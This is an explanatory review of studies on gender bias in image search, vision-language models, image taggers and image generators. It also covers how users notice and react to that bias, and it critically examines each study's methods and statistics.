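The word is neutral only if *q* · *g* is zero. Otherwise one gender gets a small bonus in every comparison, which ranking can turn into a large imbalance. Suppose a search engine has 10,000 equally good pictures of each gender. The scores for each gender follow bell curves of the same width, but the average for women is half a standard deviation higher. A random picture of a woman would outscore a random picture of a man only 64% of the time, but women would make up about 81 of the top 100, because the top of the ranking contains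 only the extreme scores.

Researchers measure this step separately by comparing the results with the pool of pictures the model searched. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) does this for captions that should be gender-neutral, such as "a person in a suit". For each caption, it divides each gender's share of the top 100 results by that gender's share of the pool, takes the logarithm and ignores the sign. The score is the larger of the two values. If the pool is balanced and the top 100 contains 81 women and 19 men, the score is |ln(0.19 / 0.5)| ≈ 0.97. A score of 0 means the results have the same gender balance as the pool.

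### From web data to models

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* also provides the most direct evidence that models take their gender associations from web data. For 2,261 social categories such as "sailor" and "homeowner", the researchers found every caption containing the word and calculated how often the picture showed only women rather than only men. They then measured how much closer the word was to pictures of women than to pictures of men in a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M.

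The two measures correlated at 0.75 to 0.84, depending on the test pictures. Squaring the correlations gives 0.57 to 0.71. The range for the image generator Stable Diffusion, which was trained on a related collection, was 0.63 to 0.64. The paper summarises these results as the data predicting 60–70% of the models' gender bias.

That percentage describes variation between categories, not the amount of bias. If a model turned shares of 55%, 60% and 65% women in the data into 60%, 70% and 80% in its output, the data would predict the output perfectly, but the model would have doubled every departure from an equal split. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) uses the term bias amplification for cases like this, where a model is more biased than its training data. A high correlation therefore can't rule out amplification. The team also didn't retrain a model on rebalanced data,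 which would be the decisive test of cause.

Some model behaviour doesn't follow from simple counts. Marin-Llobet and colleagues prompted a vision-language model to write out its reasoning about the gender of a faceless figure carrying flowers. The output included the statements that flower shops are "typically associated with women" and that the occupation is not gender-specific, but the final guess was "male". If the model had just repeated the association it described, the guess would have been "female".

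Developers also filter web data before training, often with an earlier version of CLIP. Hong and colleagues audited the filter used in the DataComp project, which scores how well each picture matches its alt text and keeps the top 30% of 12.8 billion pairs. They found that it favoured stock-photo sites and American and British news sites, and was more likely to discard data related to older women and younger men. This age pattern is consistent with the finding that women look younger than men in image search results, but the filter can't explain the Google results from 2020, which predate this dataset.

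Ghate and colleagues also found that the training dataset was the strongest predictor of bias, while the model's size and design made no significant difference. Models trained on heavily filtered datasets tended to show more bias. But the analysis pooled tests of gender, race and age bias with tests of whether models associate flowers with pleasantness more than they do insects. Better models made that harmless association more strongly, so the pooled figure may overstate how much filtering increases social bias.

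### Ranking and clicks

Two findings suggest that the selection of pictures adds its own bias. In Pew's 2018 audit, pictures of women were fewer and tended to appear lower in Google's results. Xiang and colleagues had software choose the sample pictures for a model's prompt by similarity. Choosing from a gender-balanced pool only partly reduced the resulting bias, and some of it returned in three of the six models, because the most similar pictures are not necessarily evenly split by gender. But Pew could not determine why Google ranked pictures of women lower, and Xiang and colleagues studied prompts, not a search engine.

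A search engine that learns from clicks could make the imbalance worse over time if users prefer stereotypical pictures, as some experiments suggest. No public study seems to have tested this with real click data. Researchers would need a search company's logs, the perceived gender of the people in each picture, and a period when the company randomized the order of results, since pictures near the top attract clicks partly because of their position.

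## Who notices gender bias in image search results?

Most people accept image results that lean heavily toward one gender, at least when nobody has mentioned gender to them. In the main experiment, only 21% to 33% of participants declined to call such results objective, depending on the query. The researchers concluded that sexist people are less likely to notice the bias, but their data support a narrower claim. In a larger survey, women and people of other marginalised genders were more likely than men to consider biased results harmful. People can also report strong gender patterns when researchers summarise a system's output and ask about gender directly, though some of their answers seem to reflect their expectations.

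### An experiment that kept gender out of sight

Asking people whether a page of pictures is biased makes them look for bias. To avoid this, Otterbacher, Checco and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating User Perception of Gender Bias in Image Search*, used a method they call reverse image search. They recruited 281 people on the crowdsourcing platform Crowdflower, in equal numbers from the UK, the US and India. Each person completed four parts in order:

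1. They looked at grids of nine pictures and wrote keywords describing each grid. The instructions didn't reveal that the pictures came from a search engine.
2. They answered questions about how objective search engines are and about their own experience of using them.
3. They learned that a search engine had returned the pictures, saw each query and compared it with their own description. They also rated the results from 1 (extremely subjective) to 7 (extremely objective).
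4. They completed a questionnaire that measures sexism.

Each participant saw results for ten queries, and the paper reports on five of them. Four were character traits from the team's 2017 audit of Bing, which had found that searches for some traits returned more men and others more women. Google's pictures showed mainly men for "smart person" and "aggressive person" and mainly women for "warm person" and "anxious person", so each gender was paired with one flattering trait and one unflattering one. The fifth query, "hot air balloon", was a neutral comparison. The paper doesn't give the number of women and men in each set of results, so readers can't relate people's reactions to the size of the skew.

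### Two scores for sexism

The questionnaire was the Ambivalent Sexism Inventory. Glick and Fiske (1996), in *The Ambivalent Sexism Inventory*, based it on a theory that sexism includes both open dislike of women and an admiring, protective attitude that confines them to traditional roles. They called the first hostile sexism and the second benevolent sexism. In six studies with 2,250 respondents, people who scored high on one tended to score high on the other.

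EMERGE's *Ambivalent Sexism Inventory (ASI)* reproduces all 22 statements, 11 for hostile sexism and 11 for benevolent sexism. One hostile statement is "Women exaggerate problems they have at work", and one benevolent statement is "Women should be cherished and protected by men." Other benevolent statements say that women have a purer character than men, or that a man is incomplete without a woman's love. People rate each statement from 0 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly).

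Three statements in each half run the other way, such as "In a disaster, women need not be rescued first". For these, the researcher subtracts the answer from 5 before averaging:

score = [sum of 8 ordinary answers + sum of (5 − answer) for 3 reversed statements] / 11

Someone who slightly agrees with every ordinary statement and slightly disagrees with every reversed one scores 3, while the opposite answers give a score of 2. A one-point difference is therefore substantial, because it can separate someone who leans toward benevolent sexism on every statement from someone who leans away from it on every one.

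In the 2018 experiment, men scored higher than women on both halves of the inventory. Participants in India scored highest and those in the UK lowest. The size of the gender gap is hard to judge, because the paper reports an F statistic of 216.7 for gender and benevolent sexism, which in a sample of 280 people would mean that gender explained roughly 44% of the variation. In *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans’ Implicit Bias* (2025), Sim, Brigham and colleagues gave a shorter version of the inventory to 833 Americans. Men again scored higher, but gender explained under 1% of the variation in benevolent sexism and about 9% in hostile sexism. The 2018 figure may be so much larger because the analysis counted each participant ten times, once per query, which would inflate the F statistic about tenfold. This wouldn't affect the main results, which use one rating per person for each query.

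### Most participants accepted the results

Otterbacher and colleagues counted a rating of 1 to 4 as "not objective". They left out one participant who hadn't given a gender, so the shares below are out of 280 people.

| Query | People mainly shown | Rated "not objective" | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot air balloon | – | 28 | 10% |
| Aggressive person | Men | 59 | 21% |
| Anxious person | Women | 60 | 21% |
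| Smart person | Men | 70 | 25% |
| Warm person | Women | 92 | 33% |

The cut-off is generous because it counts participants who chose 4, the midpoint of the seven-point scale, as having detected bias, even if they had no opinion. The share who leaned toward "subjective" is therefore at most the figure in the table. Even so, at least two thirds of participants rated each skewed set on the objective side.

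It is less clear that gender explains why results for the trait queries got more "not objective" ratings than those for hot air balloons. Anyone can check whether a picture shows a balloon, but whether a stranger in a photograph is warm or smart is a matter of opinion. A participant could reasonably call the trait results subjective without thinking about gender.

Trait queries that returned a balanced mix of women and men would have been a better comparison. If 25% of participants also called a balanced set "not objective", the skew toward men would explain none of the 25% for "smart person". The team's full dataset includes such queries, but the paper leaves them out of the analysis. The table is therefore good evidence that most people accepted the skewed results, but weak evidence that the others objected to the skew.

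### Do sexist people notice less?

For each query, the researchers used logistic regression to predict who would rate the results "not objective". The model included both sexism scores as well as country, age, gender and self-reported experience:

ln(odds of "not objective") = *a* + *b* · benevolent score + other terms

The coefficient *b* was −0.773 for "smart person" and −0.510 for "warm person". Raising *e* to these powers gives odds ratios:

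"smart person": e^(−0.773) ≈ 0.46

"warm person": e^(−0.510) ≈ 0.60

So for "smart person", each additional point of benevolent sexism cut the odds of a "not objective" rating by more than half. Someone with a 25% chance of giving that rating has odds of 1 to 3, or 0.33. For an otherwise similar person who scores one point higher, the odds are 0.33 × 0.46 ≈ 0.15, or a chance of about 13%. For "warm person", a one-point increase lowers a 33% chance to about 23%. These differences are large, but the paper gives no confidence intervals, so the true effects could be a good deal smaller.

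Benevolent sexism was significantly linked to being less likely to detect and report gender bias for only two of the four skewed queries. Hostile sexism was not a significant predictor in these models, even for "anxious person". The researchers thought it might be for that query, because images of women illustrating an unflattering trait should suit someone with a low opinion of women. The abstract states more broadly that the results "confirm" that sexist people are less likely to detect and report gender bias.

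Testing two scores on four queries makes eight tests, and the more tests a study runs, the more likely one is to come out significant by chance. A strict correction would require a p-value below 0.05 / 8 ≈ 0.006. The "warm person" result, with a p-value between 0.01 and 0.05, doesn't meet this threshold. The "smart person" result has a p-value between 0.001 and 0.01, so it may or may not meet it.

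The experiment can't establish that benevolent sexism matters and hostile sexism doesn't, because it could have missed real links. Only about 60 people rated "aggressive person" or "anxious person" as not objective, which is few for a model with this many predictors, and the paper omits the coefficients that weren't significant. The two kinds of sexism are also correlated, so their effects can be hard to separate in a regression that includes both.

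Otterbacher and colleagues have a theory that fits the pattern. Benevolent sexists hold positive but traditional views of women, so pictures of warm women and smart men would not surprise them. Both significant results involve positive traits, as the theory predicts. However, when Glick and Fiske validated the inventory, they found that benevolent sexism was associated with positive attitudes toward women only among men who weren't students. The theory may therefore describe some of the 280 participants much better than others.

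Another possible explanation is that some people tend to pick high numbers on any scale, which would raise both their sexism scores and their objectivity ratings. The reversed statements reduce this problem but don't remove it. Someone who strongly agreed with all 11 benevolent statements, including the contradictory ones, would score 3.6, compared with 1.4 for someone who strongly disagreed with all of them. But a tendency to pick high numbers should affect every query and both kinds of sexism, so it probably isn't the whole explanation.

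### Missing the bias, or agreeing with it?

Participants rated how objective the results were on a scale that never mentioned gender, so the ratings came closer to measuring whether people objected to the results than whether they noticed gender bias. The ratings were imprecise even as a measure of objection, because someone who called the results subjective only because the photographs looked staged would count as having detected gender bias.

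Keywords from the first part of the experiment give a better idea of what people saw. For both "smart person" and "warm person", participants who guessed the query correctly scored higher on average for benevolent and hostile sexism than those who didn't. The largest difference was in hostile sexism for "smart person" (t = 4.018).

This makes it hard to see the more sexist participants as simply less observant. Someone who associates intelligence with men may more readily think of the word "smart" when looking at a grid made up mostly of men. When that person later learns that the query was "smart person", the results seem right, and they have little reason to call them subjective. They may even have used gender as a clue. On this reading, the experiment still supports the idea that sexism affects how people judge search results, but it does so because more sexist people agree with the pictures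 rather than because they fail to see what the pictures show.

The researchers tested a similar chain with a structural equation model, which estimates several linked relationships at once. It connected participants' gender and sexism scores to their descriptions, and the descriptions to their ratings. The researchers measured the descriptions by how well the guess matched the query and by the shares of social words and positive-emotion words. Both links were significant for both queries, though the researchers call them "rather weak". All the data came from a single session, so the model can't prove that the descriptions influenced the ratings.

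Counting how many people wrote "men" or "women" without prompting would be a more direct test of noticing. The paper's category of social words is too broad for this because it also includes family relations and other social terms. The team published its data for all ten queries, so other researchers may be able to run this test. No direct replication of the experiment seems to exist.

### Women object more often than men

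In the 2018 experiment, participants' gender mattered for only one query, "warm person" (coefficient −0.690, odds ratio 0.50). The paper doesn't specify which gender the coefficient refers to, but men are coded as 1 in its other model. If the same coding applies here, men had about half the odds of women of rating those results "not objective", even after adjustment for sexism.

A much larger survey found a gap of similar size. Kingsley, Zhi and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating What Factors Influence Users’ Rating of Harmful Algorithmic Bias*, showed 2,179 people in the United States screenshots of image search results that earlier writers had criticised. Each participant saw one screenshot from each of three pairs, plus a neutral one of flowers or trees, and rated how harmful each was on a seven-point scale. The table gives the share who chose one of the three harmful ratings. The researchers'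 category of marginalised genders includes women.

| Screenshot | What the results left out | Marginalised genders | Other participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| "professor style" or "doctor" | Women, and for "doctor" also people of colour | 69.1% | 45.2% |
| "weddings" or "romantic couples" | Same-sex couples | 41.6% | 23.5% |
| "babies" or "CEO" | People of colour, and for "CEO" also women | 74.5% | 56.0% |

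After adjusting for other characteristics, the researchers found that people of marginalised genders had 1.6 to 1.9 times the odds of giving a higher harm rating. The gap also appeared for weddings and couples, where people mainly complained about sexual orientation. Women may therefore be more sensitive to exclusion in general, not only to the exclusion of women.

People who reported more everyday discrimination also gave higher harm ratings for all three pairs, as did people with friends or relatives of marginalised genders or sexual orientations. Familiarity with algorithms made no difference, so technical knowledge doesn't seem to be what people lack. Belonging to a marginalised race didn't raise the ratings either. Kingsley and colleagues also report that awareness of social bias raised the ratings, but this is less convincing because people who described themselves as "not very aware"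 gave higher ratings than those who were "very aware", at least in the adjusted estimates.

The survey says little about noticing, because its scale ran from "totally unharmful bias" to "totally harmful bias". The question told participants that the results were biased and left them to decide only whether this mattered. Their written explanations are more informative. The researchers read 108 answers from people who had rated a biased screenshot as unharmful:

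- 47 judged the results on technical grounds, such as whether they matched the query.
- 31 thought the results were diverse enough. They often mentioned race and overlooked gender or sexual orientation.
- 10 thought the results simply reflected society.

The last group had clearly noticed the imbalance and didn't object to it. Those who praised the racial diversity may not have noticed the missing women, even after reading the word "bias". Apparently, one kind of variety in search results can distract people from the absence of another. The sample included equal numbers from each pair of screenshots, so the counts don't show how common each reason is among users.

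Research on race suggests that people can miss even a complete separation between groups. Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* describes an experiment with pictures for training a system to recognise emotions. Participants failed to notice that all the happy faces were white and all the unhappy faces were Black. *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025) reports that people instead judged whether the system was racially biased by its performance. However, Black participants perceived more bias when all the unhappy faces were Black.

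If people depend on visible errors in this way, bias in image search should be particularly hard to spot. A search for "engineer" that returns only male engineers contains no obvious mistake, since every picture matches the query.

### One grid or the whole pattern

Users also have a good reason not to infer much from a single grid. bidt's *Does AI appear fairer than it actually is?*, an article from a German research institute, explains that one AI-generated picture can't reveal a bias in who appears, because the pattern emerges only across many pictures. Small sets of search results have a similar problem. Suppose a search engine shows women and men equally often overall, and a user sees nine people chosen at random. The probability that at least seven are of the same gender is:

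2 × (36 + 9 + 1) / 2⁹ = 92 / 512 ≈ 18%

More than one grid in six would look lopsided even if the engine were unbiased. A run of such grids all leaning toward men would be strong evidence of bias, but few people make many similar searches and keep count.

Ding, Bent and Wendell (2026), in *GLEaN*, tested what people understand when someone has done the counting for them. Their subject was an image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, and not a search engine. For each of 40 prompts, such as "a nurse", "a banker" and "a felon", they generated more than 1,000 pictures. Software discarded faces that were turned or tilted too far and aligned the rest by the eyes and nose. It then merged them into one portrait by taking the median colour value at each point:

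composite(*x*, *y*) = median of all the pictures' values at (*x*, *y*)

The median produces a sharper face than the mean would, but it hides features that appear in only a minority of the pictures. If 70% of the pictures have a pale background at a point beside the neck and 30% have dark hair there, the composite will be pale at that point, just as it would be if 95% had a pale background. A viewer can therefore see what kind of person is typical but not how typical. The generator's pictures of volunteers were 58% female and those of welfare recipients 56% female, yet software classified both composite portraits as men. Part of that mismatch may be because the researchers used different software for the composites and the individual pictures.

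### What people learn from a summary

The user study had 291 participants from a sample representative of the US population. About half saw all 40 portraits, and the others saw a table with the percentage of women and men and the average skin tone for each prompt. Participants then rated how the generator had depicted five broad groups, from −2 (much more female) to 2 (much more male). They couldn't return to the page and hadn't known about these groups while viewing it, so they had to generalise from memory.

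Participants recognized the most obvious patterns in both versions, rating blue-collar, white-collar and criminal roles as predominantly male, which matched the data. They spent an average of 56 seconds on the portraits and 83 seconds on the table. Ding and colleagues found no significant differences in self-reported understanding or confidence, although the table received slightly higher ratings for clarity. They conclude that portraits communicate bias as effectively as a table in less time. Their evidence is stronger for the time saving than for equal effectiveness, because they didn't test whether the remaining differences were small enough to ignore.

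Participants' ratings of the less obvious patterns did not always match what they were shown. They rated the benevolent roles as slightly more female, averaging −0.24 for the portraits and −0.39 for the table. The researchers' benevolent group consisted of activists, pastors, philanthropists, social workers and volunteers. Software classified four of the five portraits as men, and the percentages in the table average about 60% male. Some participants may also have counted nurses as benevolent, but adding them would bring the average only to about an even split.

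So even people who had just read the exact percentages reported a skew in the wrong direction, the one that stereotypes about caring women would predict. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have relied on their assumptions about image generators as well as on what they saw. Correct answers about builders and criminals are therefore weaker evidence that people noticed the skew than they seem, because people could have guessed those answers without looking at anything.

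After seeing the summaries, participants agreed less that AI treats all groups equally (from 3.39 to 2.64 on a five-point scale) and reported less trust in AI outputs (from 3.64 to 3.13). Every participant saw evidence of bias and answered straight afterwards, so some may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Republicans who saw the portraits expressed more concern than Republicans who saw the table (3.90 against 3.02), while Democrats and independents showed no such difference. This was one of two significant results among 114 tests of whether the format affected some groups differently. Chance alone would produce about one significant result at the researchers' threshold, though the p-value for this result was well below that threshold.

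The 2018 experiment and the GLEaN survey differed in too many ways to show that people miss bias in a grid but see it in a summary. The 2018 experiment never asked about gender, whereas the GLEaN survey asked about it directly, and its participants knew that the pictures came from AI. Either difference could matter as much as the format. The GLEaN survey began with an open question about what, if anything, participants had noticed. The answers would allow a fairer comparison, but the paper reports no analysis of them. A better test would randomly give people either ordinary grids or a summary of the same results, and ask both groups that open question before mentioning gender.

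Knowing that pictures come from AI may affect whether people see bias in them. *Algorithmic bias in image-generating artificial intelligence* (Messingschlager and Appel, 2026) reports an experiment with 495 participants. They considered pictures less biased when the researchers introduced them as AI-generated, but only if the pictures showed college students. For pictures of older people, the AI label led to more moral outrage. The experiment compared pictures of different age groups, so it doesn't show how such a label would affect judgements of a gender skew.

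## How do people judge biased tags and mistaken results?

People mostly judge a tagger's output by whether the tags are accurate. This makes selective tagging harder to catch than mistakes, because every tag in a biased set can be true. In US surveys, women rated mistakes that fit a gender stereotype as more harmful than neutral ones, but seeing such mistakes had no measurable effect on what people believed about women. Men were more upset by some mistakes that broke a stereotype, such as a system finding lipstick in a picture of a man.

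### Which description is fairer?

In *What Makes an Image Tagger Fair?*, Barlas, Kyriakou and colleagues (2019) showed people a photograph with two sets of tags and asked which set was fairer. One set came from Clarifai's tagger and the other from American crowdworkers, but participants didn't know this. They had to imagine that a dating site used the tags to help people search profiles.

The researchers chose eight of the grey T-shirt portraits, one for each combination of gender, race (Black or white) and looks (average or attractive). Twenty women and 20 men in the United States judged each portrait, and nobody judged more than one. Of the 320 participants, 213 (67%) preferred the crowdworkers' tags, 99 (31%) preferred Clarifai's and eight couldn't tell. The table gives the share who preferred the crowdworkers' tags.

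| Person in the portrait | Average-looking | Attractive |
|---|---|---|
| Black woman | 78% | 70% |
| White woman | 93% | 48% |
| Black man | 65% | 78% |
| White man | 75% | 28% |

The portraits of the attractive white man and woman are the exceptions, but only the man's produced a clear majority for Clarifai's tags. The woman's result was close to a tie, since 19 of the 40 participants preferred the crowdworkers' tags and at most 21 can have preferred Clarifai's.

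Participants' own gender made no significant difference. For portraits of women, 72% preferred the crowdworkers' tags, compared with 61% for portraits of men. Most of that gap comes from the portrait of the attractive white man, and four portraits of each gender are too few to support a general conclusion.

The wording of the tags also differed from portrait to portrait. The crowdworkers mentioned the attractive white woman's "bigger ears" and "lip mole", and called the attractive white man "angry" with "messy hair". Clarifai's tags for both included "friendly" and "fine-looking". A preference for kinder descriptions may partly explain participants' choices, but it can't fully explain them, because Clarifai's tags for the attractive Black man were just as kind, and 78% still preferred a list that included "tired" and "bushy eyebrows". A study would have to pair the same tags with different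 portraits, as Barlas and colleagues recommend, to separate the effect of the person pictured from the effect of the wording.

### Did "fair" just mean "accurate"?

Participants explained their choices in their own words, and the researchers recorded the themes in each explanation. Accuracy came up in 214 of the 320 explanations (67%), physical characteristics in 46%, and the difference between objective and subjective tags in 43%. Only 24 people mentioned bias, and nine mentioned racism. So most participants considered a description fair if it was correct, and many also wanted it to be free of opinion.

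However, accuracy was a broad category that included explanations preferring a specific tag such as "blue eyes" to a vague one such as "eye", which is a matter of detail rather than truth. The researchers also recorded only that a theme came up, not whether the participant meant it as praise or criticism.

A minority clearly understood "fair" differently. Among people who preferred Clarifai's tags, 30% discussed whether the tags were polite or offensive, compared with 7% of those who preferred the crowdworkers' tags. Those who preferred the crowdworkers' tags talked more about objectivity (52% compared with 25%). The paper also reports that people who chose Clarifai mentioned accuracy more often (74% compared with 52%), but these percentages are inconsistent with the total. They account for about 184 of the 214 explanations that mentioned accuracy, and the eight undecided participants can't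 have written the other 30.

Only three participants mentioned gender, but the researchers had removed all gender and age tags before the main experiment. They did so because of their first pilot study, which used the portraits of the two average-looking women. Clarifai's original tags for both women included "man" and "child". Only five of the 80 participants thought Clarifai's tags were fairer, and all five were men. Twenty-eight people focused on the age and gender tags when explaining their answers. In a second pilot without those tags, ten of 80 people, five women and five men, preferred Clarifai's tags.

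People therefore readily object to gender errors they can see. Women may object more than men, but a split of five men to no women could easily be due to chance.

### Why selective tagging is hard to notice

Each participant in this experiment saw the tags for only one person. Someone who reads "pretty" under a portrait of a woman can decide whether she is pretty, but can't see whether the tagger would have tagged an equally good-looking man "handsome", or whether it left out a tag it often gives to men. The crowdworkers who confirmed Google's labels for politicians' pictures were in a similar position.

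Katzman and colleagues point out that tags also reflect a judgement about what, and who, is important in a picture. People can see this judgement only by comparing many pictures.

Suppose a tagger returns "official" for 60% of men's portraits and 30% of women's. A congresswoman whose portrait lacks the tag learns very little about whether the tagger is biased, because 40% of her male colleagues' portraits lack it too. An auditor would need about 42 comparable portraits of each gender to have an 80% chance of detecting even this large a gap at the usual 0.05 significance level, and ordinary users have no reason to collect them.

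In *Person, Human, Neither*, Barlas, Kyriakou and colleagues found that portraits of women and Black people more often received neither the tag "person" nor the tag "human". Someone looking at a single portrait would probably not notice that these tags were missing, because the portrait so obviously shows a person.

*OpenTag* (2020) describes a platform that could make some omissions easier to see. A user uploads a picture, several taggers analyse it, and the user compares their tags side by side. If one tagger returns "doctor" and another doesn't, the user learns that the tag was possible. But the platform compares taggers rather than women and men, so a user would still have to upload similar pictures of both to find a gender bias. Researchers can also use the platform to study how people perceive the tags, and use the collected data for further audits, but the project seems to have produced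 no findings about users.

### How people judge tags of themselves

People in pictures know things about themselves that other observers don't. In *‘Expected most of the results, but some others...surprised me’*, Kasinidou, Kleanthous and Otterbacher (2021) asked 38 students (20 women and 18 men) to take a selfie with a neutral expression and upload it to Clarifai's and Imagga's taggers. The students then described how the tags made them feel and named the most and least representative ones.

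Half of the students discussed accuracy, 13 were surprised or impressed, and nine felt "weird" about the results. Only one directly mentioned that the tags were subjective. The table counts mentions rather than students because a student could name several tags.

| Type of tag | Most representative: women | Most representative: men | Least representative: women | Least representative: men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
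| Appearance | 28 | 21 | 15 | 8 |
| Personality | 25 | 9 | 16 | 16 |
| Gender | 19 | 16 | 10 | 6 |
| Age | 14 | 7 | 4 | 8 |

Both women and men most often chose as representative the tags that described appearance, such as "brunette" and "pretty". The people concerned are therefore less likely to complain about a tagger that emphasizes women's looks.

Women named personality tags as representative much more often than men did. But the students' scores on a standard personality questionnaire had almost no relation to their tags, so a tag may feel right without measuring anything. With only 38 students, though, the study could have missed a weak or moderate relation. It also didn't record how many students received a wrong gender tag, which makes the complaints about gender tags hard to interpret.

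### What blind users want to know

A description may be a blind user's only source of information about how someone looks. *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025) reports on visually impaired people who use Be My AI, a smartphone tool that uses a vision-language model to describe pictures. Its descriptions mention people's gender, age, hair and ethnicity, which participants appreciated. One found it "kind of cool" because a blind person doesn't always have that information.

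Three participants reported that the tool had got someone's gender wrong. The researchers attribute such errors to the tool's reliance on stereotypical visual cues. More participants had probably received a wrong description without noticing, because a blind user can catch the error only if they know the person or have another way to check.

One participant suggested that the tool should say "a woman with grey hair" rather than "an older woman", since grey hair is visible and age is a guess. The same approach could work for gender. A description could mention long hair and a dress and let the listener infer the person's gender. The listener might make the same mistake as the tool, but would at least know what the guess was based on. However, descriptions would be longer and would leave out the gender term that many users want.

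These reports are about errors, not selective description. It is still an open question whether blind users notice, over months of use, a difference between descriptions of women and men.

### Which mistakes do people see as stereotypes?

Mistakes in search results can also follow stereotypes. A person who searches their phone's photos for "oven" might get a picture that shows a woman but no oven. Researchers often assume that such errors are harmful without asking people. In *Measuring Machine Learning Harms from Stereotypes Requires Understanding Who Is Harmed*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in surveys and experiments with Americans.

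Ten women and ten men considered each of the 80 kinds of object labelled in the COCO collection and said whether American society stereotypically associates it with women, men or neither. A majority saw a stereotype for only 13 objects, including handbags and wine glasses (women) and ties and trucks (men). Nobody saw one for 18 others, including keyboards, though earlier research had treated a tendency to find keyboards in pictures of men as a stereotype. In a larger collection with more varied objects, a majority saw a stereotype for 249 of 600.

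Participants also disagreed about harm. Of the stereotypes about women, they most often considered the link with ovens harmful and least often the link with hair dryers. When people explained why a stereotype was harmful, 40% of the reasons were that it excluded the other gender. One person wrote that linking women with dining tables means people look down on a man who cooks dinner. Another 26% of the reasons were that the stereotype restricted the group it described, for example by implying that women must prepare dinner. When participants specified who was harmed, women named women 79% of the time and men did so 67% of the time, though the confidence intervals overlap.

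### Harmful to women, but no change in beliefs

Wang and colleagues then distinguished pragmatic harm, where people's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour toward a group get worse, from experiential harm, where a mistake makes someone feel bad.

In a test for pragmatic harm, 600 people were asked to imagine that a page of search results came from their own phone. One group saw eight results for "oven". Five were correct, and three showed women without an oven, which reinforced the stereotype. For a second group, the mistakes showed men, which violated the stereotype. A third group saw the same pictures as the first, but the query was "bowl". Every correct picture contained both an oven and a bowl, so changing the query made the mistakes neutral without changing the pictures. Other participants saw a version with hair dryers and toothbrushes. All the mistakes came from a real computer vision model.

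Participants then estimated whether women or men use these objects more and who tends to be the homemaker, and rated women's warmth and competence. They also answered questions about benevolent sexism and their feelings toward women. To measure behaviour, the researchers had them write tags and captions for new pictures of women and men. Online workers often produce the labels that models learn from, so if seeing a stereotypical mistake made people write more stereotypical tags, models trained on those tags could make similar mistakes.

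After correcting for multiple comparisons, the researchers found none of the differences they had predicted. This is good evidence against a large immediate effect, but weaker evidence against a small one. With about 100 people per object in each group, a comparison of two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations before the correction, and a lower chance after it. The experiment also tested the effect of one page with three mistakes, not of years spent using a biased system. Wang and colleagues warn against concluding that such errors are harmless.

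The results for experiential harm were different. Another 100 people rated how personally harmful they found each type of mistake, from 0 (not at all) to 9 (extremely). Women rated stereotype-reinforcing mistakes 1.06 points higher than neutral ones (95% confidence interval 0.64 to 1.47). For men the difference was 0.18 points, which was not significant. Women also rated reinforcing mistakes 0.73 points higher than violating ones, while men again showed no significant difference.

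A difference of one point on a ten-point scale is modest, and the method may have enlarged it. Everyone rated all the types of mistake in answer to a direct question about harm, which encourages comparison. The ratings are therefore better evidence of how people react when someone points out a pattern of errors than of how they feel when they find a single wrong picture among their own photos.

### Lipstick on men

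In the last experiment, 300 people rated how upset, irritated, ashamed or distressed the mistakes made them feel. This experiment used 40 objects with a gender stereotype and 20 neutral ones. Women rated mistakes that reinforced a stereotype 0.67 points worse than neutral mistakes, and men rated them 0.33 points worse. Women also rated them worse than mistakes that violated a stereotype, while men rated the violating mistakes worse.

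Wang and colleagues traced much of this disagreement to wearable objects, which included lipstick, handbags and football helmets. The table shows the average rating for mistakes that reinforce a stereotype minus the average for mistakes that violate one, so a negative number means that violating the stereotype seemed worse. The last row adds the paper's estimate of the extra effect for wearable objects to the figure for other objects. For men, that is −0.03 − 0.94 = −0.97.

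| Objects | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 0.25 | −0.34 |
| 27 not worn | 0.49 | −0.03 |
| 13 worn | −0.20 | −0.97 |

Men hardly distinguished between the two kinds of mistake for objects such as ovens and trucks, but for wearable objects they rated stereotype violations almost a point worse. Women's ratings for wearable objects leaned slightly the same way, though this doesn't show in the figures for all 40 objects. Nine of the 13 wearable objects are stereotypically associated with women, so the result mostly reflects reactions to a system mistakenly detecting feminine items on men. The researchers did not preregister this analysis, so it needs to be replicated.

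They offer several possible explanations. Men may feel that they can lose their manhood and must keep proving it, so that a link with lipstick threatens it. The ratings may also reflect hostility to people whose appearance doesn't match the gender others perceive. Or linking a man with lipstick may simply look like a more glaring error, which irritates people more. That would help explain why women's ratings leaned the same way, but the combined score for the four feelings can't separate irritation from shame.

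The explanation matters when using such ratings to decide which errors to fix first. A developer who sought only to minimise reported distress would give high priority to errors that tag men with lipstick or handbags, and might cater to prejudice against men who wear them. Wang and colleagues argue that complaints rooted in such prejudice should count for less. Applying that rule would require knowing why each person was upset, which can't be determined from a score from 0 to 9.

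## Do biased images change what people believe and decide?

Pictures can change what people say about a job or an institution right after seeing them. In experiments that varied the share of women shown, a ten-point change in that share moved people's answers by between less than one and nearly seven percentage points. The effect was smallest for familiar occupations and largest for jobs most participants knew nothing about. Many of these experiments used sets of pictures far more lopsided than typical search results. Nearly all the measurements were taken within minutes, so the experiments are better evidence of immediate reactions than of lasting beliefs.

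### Familiar occupations

Kay and colleagues ended their 2015 paper by testing whether search results affect people's estimates of how many women work in an occupation. Americans recruited on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, estimated women's share of as many occupations as they liked. They also answered questions about education, prestige and whether the occupation was growing, partly to distract them from gender. Two weeks later, the same people saw a set of pictures for each occupation, in which the researchers had manipulated the gender mix. Participants picked one picture for a business presentation and answered the four questions again.

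The researchers fitted this equation to the answers, with all shares written as numbers from 0 to 1:

second estimate = 0.074 + 0.070 · (share of women shown) + 0.803 · (first estimate)

For someone whose first estimate was 30%, it predicts the following:

only men shown: 0.074 + 0 + 0.241 ≈ 31.5%

half women shown: 0.074 + 0.035 + 0.241 ≈ 35.0%

only women shown: 0.074 + 0.070 + 0.241 ≈ 38.5%

Switching from all men to all women therefore raises the estimate by seven points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 12. The paper describes manipulated results as "shifting estimations on average ~7%", which is easy to misread as the effect of ordinary search results. In the paper's audit, an occupation with 50% women had about 43.5% women in its pictures. That 6.5-point gap would lower the estimate by only about half a point.

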